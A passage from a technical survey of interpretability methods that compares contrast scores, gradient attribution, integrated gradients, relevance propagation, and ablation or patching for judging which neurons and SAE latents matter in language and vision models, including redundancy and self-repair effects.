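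*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for neurons that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word, such as "match" or "light". In GPT-2, ablating the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. Ablating the same number of neurons that don't distinguish the senses had little effect on either set of sentences. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating the selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as ablating matched or random groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much, so selectivity may be a weaker guide to importance in larger models.

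### Frequency and matched controls

Hoang and colleagues selected latents by frequency and tested them as a group. They gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random phrase;
- giving the label that the prompt attaches to certain words;
- completing rules about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a";
- translating a word after a few examples.

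The analysis used only prompts that the model answered correctly. For each task, it kept the latents that were active at the final token on at least 90% of the prompts and also passed a similar test within most groups of related prompts. In dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, between 4 and 78 met both criteria.

They then zeroed each selected set at the final token. As controls, they zeroed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for frequency and average activation strength. The table shows the percentage of answers that remained correct for the selected set, with the average for the controls in brackets. The three kinds of SAE differ in how they keep most latents at zero.

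| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Labels | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Rules | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

The selected set did more damage in all twelve comparisons, often far more. In the TopK dictionary, zeroing nine latents cut accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%.

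It's harder to say what this implies about frequency, because the controls can't have matched the selected latents exactly. Hoang and colleagues selected every latent that passed their frequency test, so every control must have failed it. An exact match in frequency and strength would have ruled out both as explanations for the difference in damage, but some of that difference may come from the controls being active on fewer prompts. Frequency clearly helped to find sets of latents that matter, but the experiment doesn't isolate how much of their effect it predicts, or show that each latent in a set is necessary.

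*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that frequency is informative in itself. It compares the rarest tenth of an SAE's latents with equally rare latents from an untrained, random dictionary. Ablating the trained latents changed the model's output about 0.68 times as much as ablating the random ones. When each change was divided by the size of the edit, the ratio rose to 1.69, so the trained latents had the larger effect relative to edit size. With this correction, frequency did not predict causal effect in either dictionary. Its apparent effect had come from differences in edit size, so a study that ranks latents by frequency also has to control for edit size.

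### When a contrast score picks up something else

A contrast score can be high because the two sets of examples differ in some way other than the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines latents that fire more on text containing reasoning than on other text. Such a latent may only be responding to words that are common in reasoning, in which case it would separate the two sets well even if it had nothing to do with how the model reasons. Adding the latent's direction might still change what the model writes, so a successful steering experiment wouldn't rule out that the latent only responds to those words.

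Differences in the overall size of a model's activations can also make a latent fire more strongly on some inputs than others. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) looks for latents in Gemma 3 4B that distinguish coherent statements from contradictions and other kinds of statement. Several of the candidates were active on nearly every prompt and differed only in how strongly they fired. For some of these, activation had an absolute correlation of up to 0.91 with the length of the model's whole activation vector. These latents may have differed between kinds of statement only because the model's activations were larger overall for some kinds.

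Scores based on frequency have the opposite problem when too many units fire on everything. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes an SAE trained from scratch on a model that answers questions about images. The researchers scored latents by how much more often they fired on questions about spatial relations. The top candidates all tied because they fired on every such question, so the score couldn't separate latents specific to the task from latents that are always on. The researchers tested ten of these candidates, and none had a causal effect.

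### Choosing latents for steering

Researchers who want to steer a model with an SAE usually score every latent on contrasting examples, such as polite and toxic text, and combine the top k into one direction. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether the highest-scoring latents are the best ones to use. They compared four scores: difference of means, difference in frequency, a combination of the two, and mutual information. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B to change the sentiment of a text, make it less toxic, and control how the model handles conflicts between sources of knowledge.

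The scores are useful. Steering with latents chosen by difference of means raised Llama-2-7B's success rate from 38% to 60% on the sentiment tests and from 63% to 81% on the toxicity tests. As Liu, Wang and Zou increased k from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, which suggests that many lower-ranked latents contribute nothing or push the output in the wrong direction.

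They also kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with a random sample from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 random samples worked better than the original top 100. This suggests that the exact order around the cutoff matters little, but it doesn't show that the ranking is poor on average, since a few of 32 samples could beat even a good ranking by luck.

Liu, Wang and Zou blame feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents. One may fire often and score highly while another with a similar direction fires less and scores poorly, even though adding either direction would push the model the same way. They therefore took some of the highest-scoring latents and filled the remaining places with latents with similar decoder directions. On the two smaller models, this raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and score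 that they tested, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, for the difference-of-means score on toxicity in Llama-2-7B. On the larger Gemma3-12B, most gains were also small, and one result got slightly worse.

Choosing the top latents by score is therefore suboptimal, but not by much in most of these tests. However, the tests compare whole sets of latents, and a set can steer well even if half of its members do nothing, so they provide little evidence about any single latent.

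Contrast scores are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the researchers took the 300 latents with the highest contrast scores from dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072. They then tested each latent's effect on the model's output and dropped those below a threshold. All 300 passed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 75 did in the worst case. Contrast scores can't guarantee which latents will pass, because two networks can have identical activations and use them differently.

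## The case for gradient attribution

The gradient depends on how the rest of the network uses a unit, which a record of activations does not show. Attribution multiplies the gradient by a proposed change in activation, and it takes little enough compute to apply to every unit in a large model. It fails where the network is too nonlinear for a linear approximation to be accurate.

### Deriving attribution

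Choose an output, such as a logit difference, and let m(a) be its value when one unit has activation a. If a researcher changes the activation to a′ and lets the later layers respond, the causal effect is

m(a′) − m(a)

Finding this exactly takes another run of the model. For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem gives a different expression for m(a′):

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a) m′(a) + ½(a′ − a)² m″(c)

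Here m′(a) is the gradient, m″ is the curvature, and c is some number between a and a′. Subtracting m(a) from both sides and dropping the curvature term leaves the attribution:

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) m′(a)

The baseline a′ determines which intervention this estimates. Suppose a unit has activation 4 and gradient 0.5 on one prompt, activation 5 on a second prompt, and an average activation of 3 over some dataset.

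| Baseline | Intervention estimated | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero ablation | (0 − 4) × 0.5 = −2 |
| Average | Mean ablation | (3 − 4) × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Second prompt | Activation patching | (5 − 4) × 0.5 = +0.5 |

All three estimates could be accurate, because they are for different interventions. With a zero baseline, researchers usually drop the minus sign and report a · m′(a), or gradient times activation, so that a positive score means the unit raises the output.

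The choice of baseline matters a lot for massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one has an average value of about 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. A zero baseline therefore multiplies its gradient by about 2,557, while a mean baseline typically multiplies it by a number closer to 141.

Gradient times activation solves the problem of scale. Doubling an SAE latent's activation and halving its decoder vector also halves its gradient, so the product stays the same. In the four-unit network, the product equals every unit's contribution exactly because the output is linear. In a real network, the error grows roughly with the square of the change in activation, so attribution is most reliable for small changes.

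### Why one backward pass is enough

The forward pass computes every activation. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. To compute a unit's gradient, it multiplies the gradient of each unit it feeds directly by how strongly that receiving unit responds to it, then adds the products. The receiving units' gradients have already been computed, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation at every token. For an SAE latent, the gradient is the dot product of its decoder direction with the gradient of the residual stream, which takes very little extra computation.

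With a zero baseline, gradient attribution scores every unit using one forward and one backward pass. A mean baseline also requires the averages, which a researcher can compute once, and a baseline taken from a second prompt requires one more forward pass. Ablation requires a separate forward pass for each unit. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat each neuron at each token as a separate unit and count 2.7 billion to test in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

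One advantage of ablation is that a single run shows how one unit affects every output, whereas a backward pass covers every unit but only one output. Ablation is therefore the better choice for a researcher who cares about a thousand outputs and three units.

### From pruning to language models

Researchers first used these scores to make networks smaller. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) reports that Mozer proposed in 1988 to multiply each unit's activation by a gate and measure the gradient with respect to that gate. When the gate is set to 1, this gradient equals a · m′(a). In Optimal Brain Damage (1990), LeCun and colleagues used the curvature term instead, because they assumed that the gradient of the loss is about zero after training.

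Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, went back to the first-order term. They pointed out that the gradient may average zero over a dataset without being zero on each image. If removing a feature map would raise the loss by 2 on one image and lower it by 2 on another, the average change is zero even though the map affects the loss on both. So they took the absolute value of the term on each image before averaging. The direct alternative was to remove each of the 4,224 feature maps in their network, VGG-16, and measure the loss each time. The 2019 paper squares the first-order term instead, and reports a rank correlation above 0.93 between its scores and the measured effects in image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

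In 2022 Neel Nanda applied the idea to language models, using a second prompt as the baseline, and called it attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used it as a filter, ranking every unit by attribution and then patching only the top ones. Patching reveals which units were ranked too high, but units ranked too low are never tested. They therefore compared methods by how many forward passes it took to find the units with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of units. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

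### What could move the output and what did

The gradient alone measures how much the output would change if a unit became slightly more active. Gradient times activation estimates how much the unit's current activation contributes to the output. The two measures can rank units very differently, especially in an SAE, where most latents are inactive.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied the vision model DINOv3, which divides an image into patches and collects information about the whole image in a summary token. They trained one SAE on the patches and another on the summary token. To find the patch latents that support a given summary latent, they computed each patch latent's sensitivity (the gradient of the summary latent along the patch latent's decoder direction), multiplied it by the patch latent's activation, and added up the absolute values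 over the relevant patches. These are the top four patch latents for one summary latent:

| Patch latent | Average activation | Average sensitivity | Attribution | Rank by attribution | Rank by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14716 | 339.67 | 0.016 | 79.14 | 1st | 3rd |
| 10967 | 238.85 | 0.004 | 24.86 | 2nd | 146th |
| 9392 | 59.24 | 0.008 | 18.21 | 3rd | 20th |
| 7323 | 33.04 | 0.006 | 16.43 | 4th | 51st |

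Latent 10967 ranks 2nd by attribution but 146th by sensitivity, because it has a small gradient and a very large activation. The opposite case, a large gradient with little or no activation, is much more common. Of the 128 most sensitive latents Gu and colleagues picked, 96% were inactive in the relevant patches, so zeroing them there would have done nothing.

Sensitivity is still the right measure for a researcher who wants to switch a latent on. When the additions were small, adding the directions of the most sensitive latents moved the summary latent slightly more than adding those of the top latents by attribution. With larger additions, the response leveled off sooner, as expected of a score that is accurate only near the starting point.

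Gu and colleagues also steered individual patch latents to test the attribution scores. Steering the top-ranked latents changed the summary latent by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active latents and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked ones. The top latents are more active, so the edits to them were larger. Relative to the size of the edit, the change was 1.94% for the top latents and 0.20% for the random ones, so edit size explains only part of the gap.

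An older comparison with ablation supports the same conclusion. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) ablated the ten highest-scoring feature maps under each method, one at a time, for each of 100 ImageNet photos, and measured the fall in the predicted class's score. This fall had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation and 0.07 with activation alone. They warn that the test favors gradient times activation, since ablating one map at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. That objection is fair if the aim is to find the best theory of importance, but not if it is to predict the effects of single ablations with little compute.

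### Saturation and overshoot

Suppose a unit has activation a and the output is min(1, a), which rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a = 3 the gradient is zero, so the unit's attribution is zero, even though zeroing the unit would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Gradient attribution can also make the opposite error and overestimate a unit's effect. If the output is max(0, a − 2), then at a = 3 the gradient is 1 and the attribution is 3 × 1 = 3, but zeroing the unit lowers the output by only 1.

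Integrated gradients fix both errors by measuring the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the actual activation, instead of only at the end:

integrated gradient = (a − a′) × average of m′ along the path from a′ to a

For min(1, a), the path runs from a = 0 to a = 3. The gradient is 1 over the first third and 0 over the rest, so its average is ⅓ and the attribution is 3 × ⅓ = 1.

| Output | Gradient at a = 3 | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradient | Cost of zeroing |
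|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, a − 2) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For a single unit, the integrated gradient equals the ablation effect because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the total change in the function. In practice, researchers measure the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.6, and so on up to 3), the two estimates are 0.9 and 1.2.

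Measuring the gradient ten times for one unit takes longer than ablating the unit once. Integrated gradients save time only if many units move along their paths together, and then each unit's result may differ from its own ablation effect.

Saturation is common in the attention heads of language models. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. At a score of 6 (relative to the other tokens), the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If patching lowers the score to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient estimate of that fall is about 0.03.

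Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important units that attribution patching missed were keys and queries with large changes in attention. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched key or query, then uses the gradient only to estimate what happens afterwards. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

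### Effects that cancel

A unit can affect the output along several paths. It may raise a logit directly and also activate a later layer that lowers the same logit. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which makes the unit look a tenth as important as it is.

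AtP\* deals with this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. Blocking the layer that carries the −9 leaves an estimate of +10, so the unit no longer looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues repeat this for every layer and average the absolute values of the estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. In an example from Pythia-12B, this step recovered three neurons that attribution had badly underrated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, a sign of heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect on the output, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why attribution missed it.

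The step is less useful when a researcher averages over many prompts, because a unit whose effects nearly cancel on one prompt often has a clear effect on another. Averaging helps only if it uses absolute values, for the same reason as in pruning.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to units inside a network. Their method moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. All the units change as the input changes. A unit's conductance is the sum, over the steps, of its change in activation times the output's gradient with respect to it:

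conductance = Σ (gradient at step k) × (activation at step k − activation at step k − 1)

If the steps are small enough, the conductances in any one layer add up to the difference between the output on the real image and the output on the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this property completeness. Gradient times activation doesn't have it, as the saturated unit shows.

When units duplicate each other, completeness can lead conductance to credit a unit even though ablating it alone changes nothing. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b) and both units go from 0 to 1 together. At the end, both gradients are zero. Zeroing either unit alone changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each unit's conductance is 0.5, which seems a sensible way to share the credit but poorly predicts the effect of ablating either unit alone. This may partly explain why conductance had a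 correlation of only 0.79 with single ablations in the ImageNet test, compared with 0.92 for gradient times activation.

In another test, Dhamdhere and colleagues used each method to choose a few feature maps, then trained classifiers to tell classes apart using only those maps. With five maps, average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for activation. Maps do well in this test if they carry information about the class, so it is closer to a test of selectivity than of causal effect. But they also found that ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance maps, out of 5,484, was enough to change the network's prediction.

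### Relevance propagation

Averaging gradients over ten points takes about ten times as long as measuring one. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, get around this by changing the backward pass. They treat parts of the network's nonlinear operations as constants, fixed at their values on the current input:

- Normalization layers divide activations by their overall size. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
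- In attention heads, RelP treats the attention weights as constants.
- Smooth activation functions multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- Gated layers multiply two values that both depend on the input. RelP halves the gradient through the multiplication.

The same trick works on the saturated unit. At a = 3, min(1, a) is 1, which is the same as multiplying a by ⅓. Holding that factor constant gives a slope of ⅓ and a score of 3 × ⅓ = 1, with no averaging. In gated layers, the score must be halved because multiplication counts the input twice. For example, if the output is a × a, then at a = 3 it equals 9, but gradient times activation is 6 × 3 = 18.

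These rules are designed around a zero baseline and can still be wrong with a different one. If patching lowers the saturated unit from 3 to 2, the rule predicts that the output will fall by ⅓, but the output stays at 1.

RelP nonetheless predicts activation patching well in the tests so far. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on eight models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 100 prompt pairs like the one about John and Mary. For the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. These outputs come from whole blocks, where patching changes many values at once, so we can't assume that attribution is this inaccurate for single neurons or latents.

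The improvement was smaller for attention head outputs. Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it also cannot credit a unit for changing where a later head attends. AtP\* recalculates those weights instead.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, and it took ten backward passes where RelP took one. For SAE latents in the residual stream, though, RelP was no better than integrated gradients.

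Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for RelP on a benchmark for finding which connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks matter for a task. Ordinary attribution patching also scored 0.08, and two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16. The repairs are useful, but none is reliably better than ordinary attribution patching.

### Reversing and sorting numbers

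The most pessimistic recent evidence about gradients comes from Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model had four layers with four attention heads each. Counting the four feed-forward blocks, this gives 20 components to rank. Ye ranked them by gradient and by the accuracy lost when each one was ablated, and computed the correlation between the two rankings:

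| Task | Models (random seeds) | Correlation, mean ablation | Correlation, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The two types of ablation give similar results, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the drop. On sorting, the correlation under mean ablation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across seeds. Some of this spread is probably noise, because with only 20 components, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.23. But the gap between the two tasks is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

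However, Ye didn't test attribution as defined here. Ye scored each component by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, which includes no activation or baseline. This score measures how much the loss would change if training changed the weights slightly, so it resembles the gradient alone. On sorting, these gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, and the heads whose importance was overestimated were concentrated in the second layer. We can't tell from these results whether multiplying by a change in activation would have corrected some of this.

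Ye also argues that overrated components are redundant with one another. On sorting, ablating one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but a fair prediction would add up the individual losses instead of using the average for one component. Ye's counts imply three or four overrated heads per model, which would put the ratio nearer 4. That is still strong evidence of redundancy. It also suggests that the gradient was not simply wrong about these heads, since accuracy depended on them as a group.

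Ye leaves open whether the pattern holds in pretrained language models. The figures of 0.72 and 0.27 are a poor guide to such models. They come from tiny models tested on longer lists than they were trained on, the components were whole heads and blocks, and few people would use the same score to rank latents. The direct evidence from larger models is more encouraging. Attribution patching worked well on neurons in Pythia-12B, as did RelP in Llama 3.1 8B, and attribution and ablation correlated at about 0.8 in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of these tests used short prompts with one clearly defined next token, so they may be easier than the cases researchers care about most.

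Redundancy is the part of Ye's result most likely to carry over to larger models, because it doesn't depend on a model being small. It is also hard to check for. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the lower-ranked units to estimate the largest effect that a ranking could have missed, but their calculation assumes that the effects of different units roughly add up, which isn't true of units that can substitute for each other.

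## The case for ablation and patching

Ablation and patching change a unit and measure the result, which attribution only estimates. If a unit is responsible for the model answering "Mary", then without that unit the model would have answered differently or with a smaller margin. That is a claim about a run that didn't take place. Recorded activations describe only the run that did, and a gradient describes only runs very close to it.

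Ablation and patching work however nonlinear the network is, and they show whether a unit supports or opposes an answer. But the measured effect also depends on what replaces the unit's activation and on what the other units do, and either can make the unit look far more or less important than it is.

### A patching experiment and an ablation experiment

*From Correlation to Cause* uses both methods on the GPT-2 small task about John, Mary and the book. The patching experiment looks for attention heads that bring the answer to the last token:

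1. Write two prompts that are identical except for the names, such as one about John and Mary and one about Tom and Jane.
2. Run the model on the John-and-Mary prompt and save each head's output at the last token.
3. Run the model on the Tom-and-Jane prompt, but overwrite one head's output at the last token with the saved one.
4. Measure how far this moves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" towards its value on the John-and-Mary prompt. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means that the patch closed the whole gap.
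5. Repeat for each of the model's 144 heads.

Head 9 in layer 9 scored 1.02, so this head alone was enough to restore the original preference. Two other heads scored 0.32 and 0.11, and head 7 in layer 10 scored −0.54. A score can exceed 1 because the scores don't have to add up to 1 and some are negative. Earlier work on this task had already identified the three highest-scoring heads.

The ablation experiment tests latents from an SAE with 1,024 latents, trained on the last token's activations in layer 9. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one latent fires strongly when that name is the answer (30 to 52 on average) and weakly when it is the wrong name (0 to 7). To ablate a latent, the experimenter computes its activation, subtracts its contribution from the residual stream, and runs the later layers. This lowered the logit difference by about 0.67 when the latent's name was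 the answer and barely changed it otherwise.

The ablations, unlike the activations, showed which latents mattered most. The latent for "Sid" fired 321 times as strongly when Sid was the answer as when he wasn't, but ablating it had an effect of only 0.34. For "Jane" the ratio was 19 and the effect was 1.16. Across ten latents, the correlation between the ratio and the effect was −0.56, though with so few latents this could be chance.

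The other appeared when the prompts were reworded to "it was John who handed a book to". The latents still fired at 80–90% of their former strength, but the average damage from ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For Sid it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Someone monitoring only their activations would have seen little change, although the model now depended on these latents much less.

### What to put in the unit's place

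Each type of replacement asks a different question:

- Zero ablation asks what the model would do if the unit contributed nothing.
- Mean ablation asks what it would do if the unit had its usual value, which carries no information about this particular input.
- Resample ablation replaces the activation with the value from a randomly chosen input, usually averaging over several draws. It asks what the model would do if the unit carried information about something else.

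Activation patching is like resampling, except that the researcher chooses the other input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. They study prompts that ask whether a statement is true, and pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. Take a unit with activation 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, so that the midpoint is 5. If we replace its activation with v, the dose is

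dose = (v − midpoint) / (original activation − midpoint)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's signal as it was, 0 removes the signal, and −1 reverses it.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch from the other statement | 4 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Zeroing this unit makes its signal five times as strong on both statements, and reverses it on the true one, rather than removing it. The dose also varies from pair to pair. It is largest when the two activations are close together, which is where the unit distinguishes the statements least. Ahmad and colleagues therefore argue that the dose in ordinary ablation studies depends on the data rather than on the experimenter's choice.

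Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1% of residual-stream dimensions whose activation size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these dimensions together and measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence. The correlation between the drops under zero ablation and those under mean ablation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

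The high correlations are less reassuring than they look, because in the five models where the two interventions agreed, the mean activation was within about 0.0001 of zero, making the interventions almost the same. As described, the mean was a single number averaged over all units and layers, not each unit's own mean. In GPT-2, where mean activations are often well away from zero, the choice of intervention made a real difference.

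A correlation also doesn't measure the overall size of the drops. Replacing the selected units' activations with zeros lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, and replacing them with means lowered it by 7.9. For random units, the drops were 1.7 points with zeros and 5.8 with means. The difference between selected and random units was therefore about 6 points with zeros but only about 2 with means. These figures are for large sets of units, and agreement between the two methods could be better or worse for single units.

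### When two units do the same job

In the earlier example, the output is min(1, a + b) and both units have activation 1. Zeroing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, zeroing both lowers it by 1, and both gradients are zero. Single ablation and gradient attribution would therefore rank these units below one that adds 0.01 to the output, even though the output depends entirely on the pair. Ranking by activation strength would at least keep them as candidates.

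Joint ablation removes several units at once. The interaction between two units is the drop in output from removing both, minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Here, removing both lowers the output by 1 and removing either alone doesn't change it, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A positive interaction is a sign of redundancy. If the output were min(a, b), the model would need both units. Removing either or both would lower the output by 1, so the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

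Real networks can be almost as extreme as the toy example. In one of Ye's sorting models, the gradient overrated some components. Removing these one at a time raised accuracy by half a point on average, but removing them all together lowered it from 73% to zero. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) likewise describes a language model that uses certain features even though the individual units that track them are redundant.

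Patching in the opposite direction can reveal a redundant unit without a joint ablation. Start from a run in which both units are at zero, and restore only a:

| Output | Cost of removing a from the intact run | Gain from restoring a to a run with neither |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 |

Restoring a unit's activation detects redundant units that removal misses, but it misses units that have an effect only in combination with another unit. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the difference between the two measurements is exactly the interaction between the unit and the rest of the network. This interaction is small when the two prompts are similar, because neither the unit nor the rest of the network changes much between them.

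Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small in both directions. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the John-and-Mary task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A researcher who reports only one direction may therefore get a ranking very different from the one the other direction would give.

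### Fifteen latents and 98% accuracy

*From Correlation to Cause* also reports that zeroing the fifteen most name-selective latents together left 98.4% of the answers correct and lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33. It concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task.

That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The ten latents listed in detail belong to ten different names. On a prompt whose answer is Mary, the latents for Sid, Jane and the others have almost nothing to do, so zeroing all ten removes roughly one relevant latent. If each latent costs 0.67 on its own name's prompts, and ten of the 16 names have such a latent, the average cost without any redundancy should be about

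0.67 × 10/16 = 0.42

Zeroing the top ten together worsened performance by 0.39, about what we'd expect from adding up their individual effects.

Accuracy hardly moved because the model started with a large margin, and losing 0.67 out of 3.71 rarely changes which name scores higher. The fifteen latents also account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so most of the variance was still available to later layers. A better test of redundancy would zero several latents that respond to the same name and check whether zeroing them together does more damage than zeroing them separately.

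### Self-repair

Sometimes a unit contributes little until another is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads in several models and on general text, though the compensation was noisy and incomplete. This self-repair makes the ablated component look less important than it is. It also makes responsibility ambiguous, because we could credit either the layer that has the effect in the intact model or the layers that can take over.

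*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, and earlier work had identified eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the backups held at their original outputs, removing the main heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

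Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be impossible to identify from the intact model. For example, suppose a network outputs max(a, b), where a = 2 and b = 1, and ignores a third unit, c = 1. Units b and c have the same activation and a gradient of zero, and removing either one changes nothing. They differ only after a is removed, when removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0 and removing c still has no effect.

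Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. With the best score based on the intact model alone, a version of AtP\*, the figure was 67%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method found the backups no better than chance, so the result depends on removing the right heads. How well the method works elsewhere is less clear, because in tests on four groups of heads with different roles, the rank correlation between its scores and directly measured repair was positive but averaged only 0.12.

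Ahmad and colleagues think "repair" is the wrong description. Suppose one unit adds 10 to a logit, and a later unit subtracts 60% of whatever the first one adds, so the net contribution is 4. If we zero the first unit, the logit falls by 4, not 10, because the subtraction stops too. The later unit is following the same rule as before, even though the change in its output makes up for 6 of the missing 10.

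To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four models that carried 53–57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict on a statement. They varied the dose given to these neurons from 1 to −1 and measured the contributions of 81 later directions that the neurons could influence. The contribution of a backup that switched on in an emergency should stay flat and then rise at some point. Instead, 68 of the 81 contributions changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of them rose as the neurons' signal fell, as the later unit's would in the example. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model.

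These results come from one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights were linked to words about truth, so the results don't rule out dormant backups in general. But where they are right, single ablation is accurate. In the example, the unit's total effect on the output, including its effects through later units, is 4, and its direct effect alone is 10.

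### How SAEs divide one dominant direction

Redundancy makes units look less important than they are. Delisle and Tan found that SAE latents can also seem too important, reaching the top of an ablation ranking because of chance in a single training run.

The cause is massive activations, the few huge values that barely depend on the text. In the middle layers of the models studied, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE has to reconstruct this component. One latent pointing along PC1 would be enough, but two latents that point mostly in other directions can reconstruct it equally well if their parts outside PC1 cancel.

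Suppose the signal along PC1 is 100, and two latents point 75 degrees away from it on opposite sides. If each has an activation of 193, each contributes 50 along PC1 and 187 sideways. The sideways parts cancel, leaving a sum of 100 along PC1.

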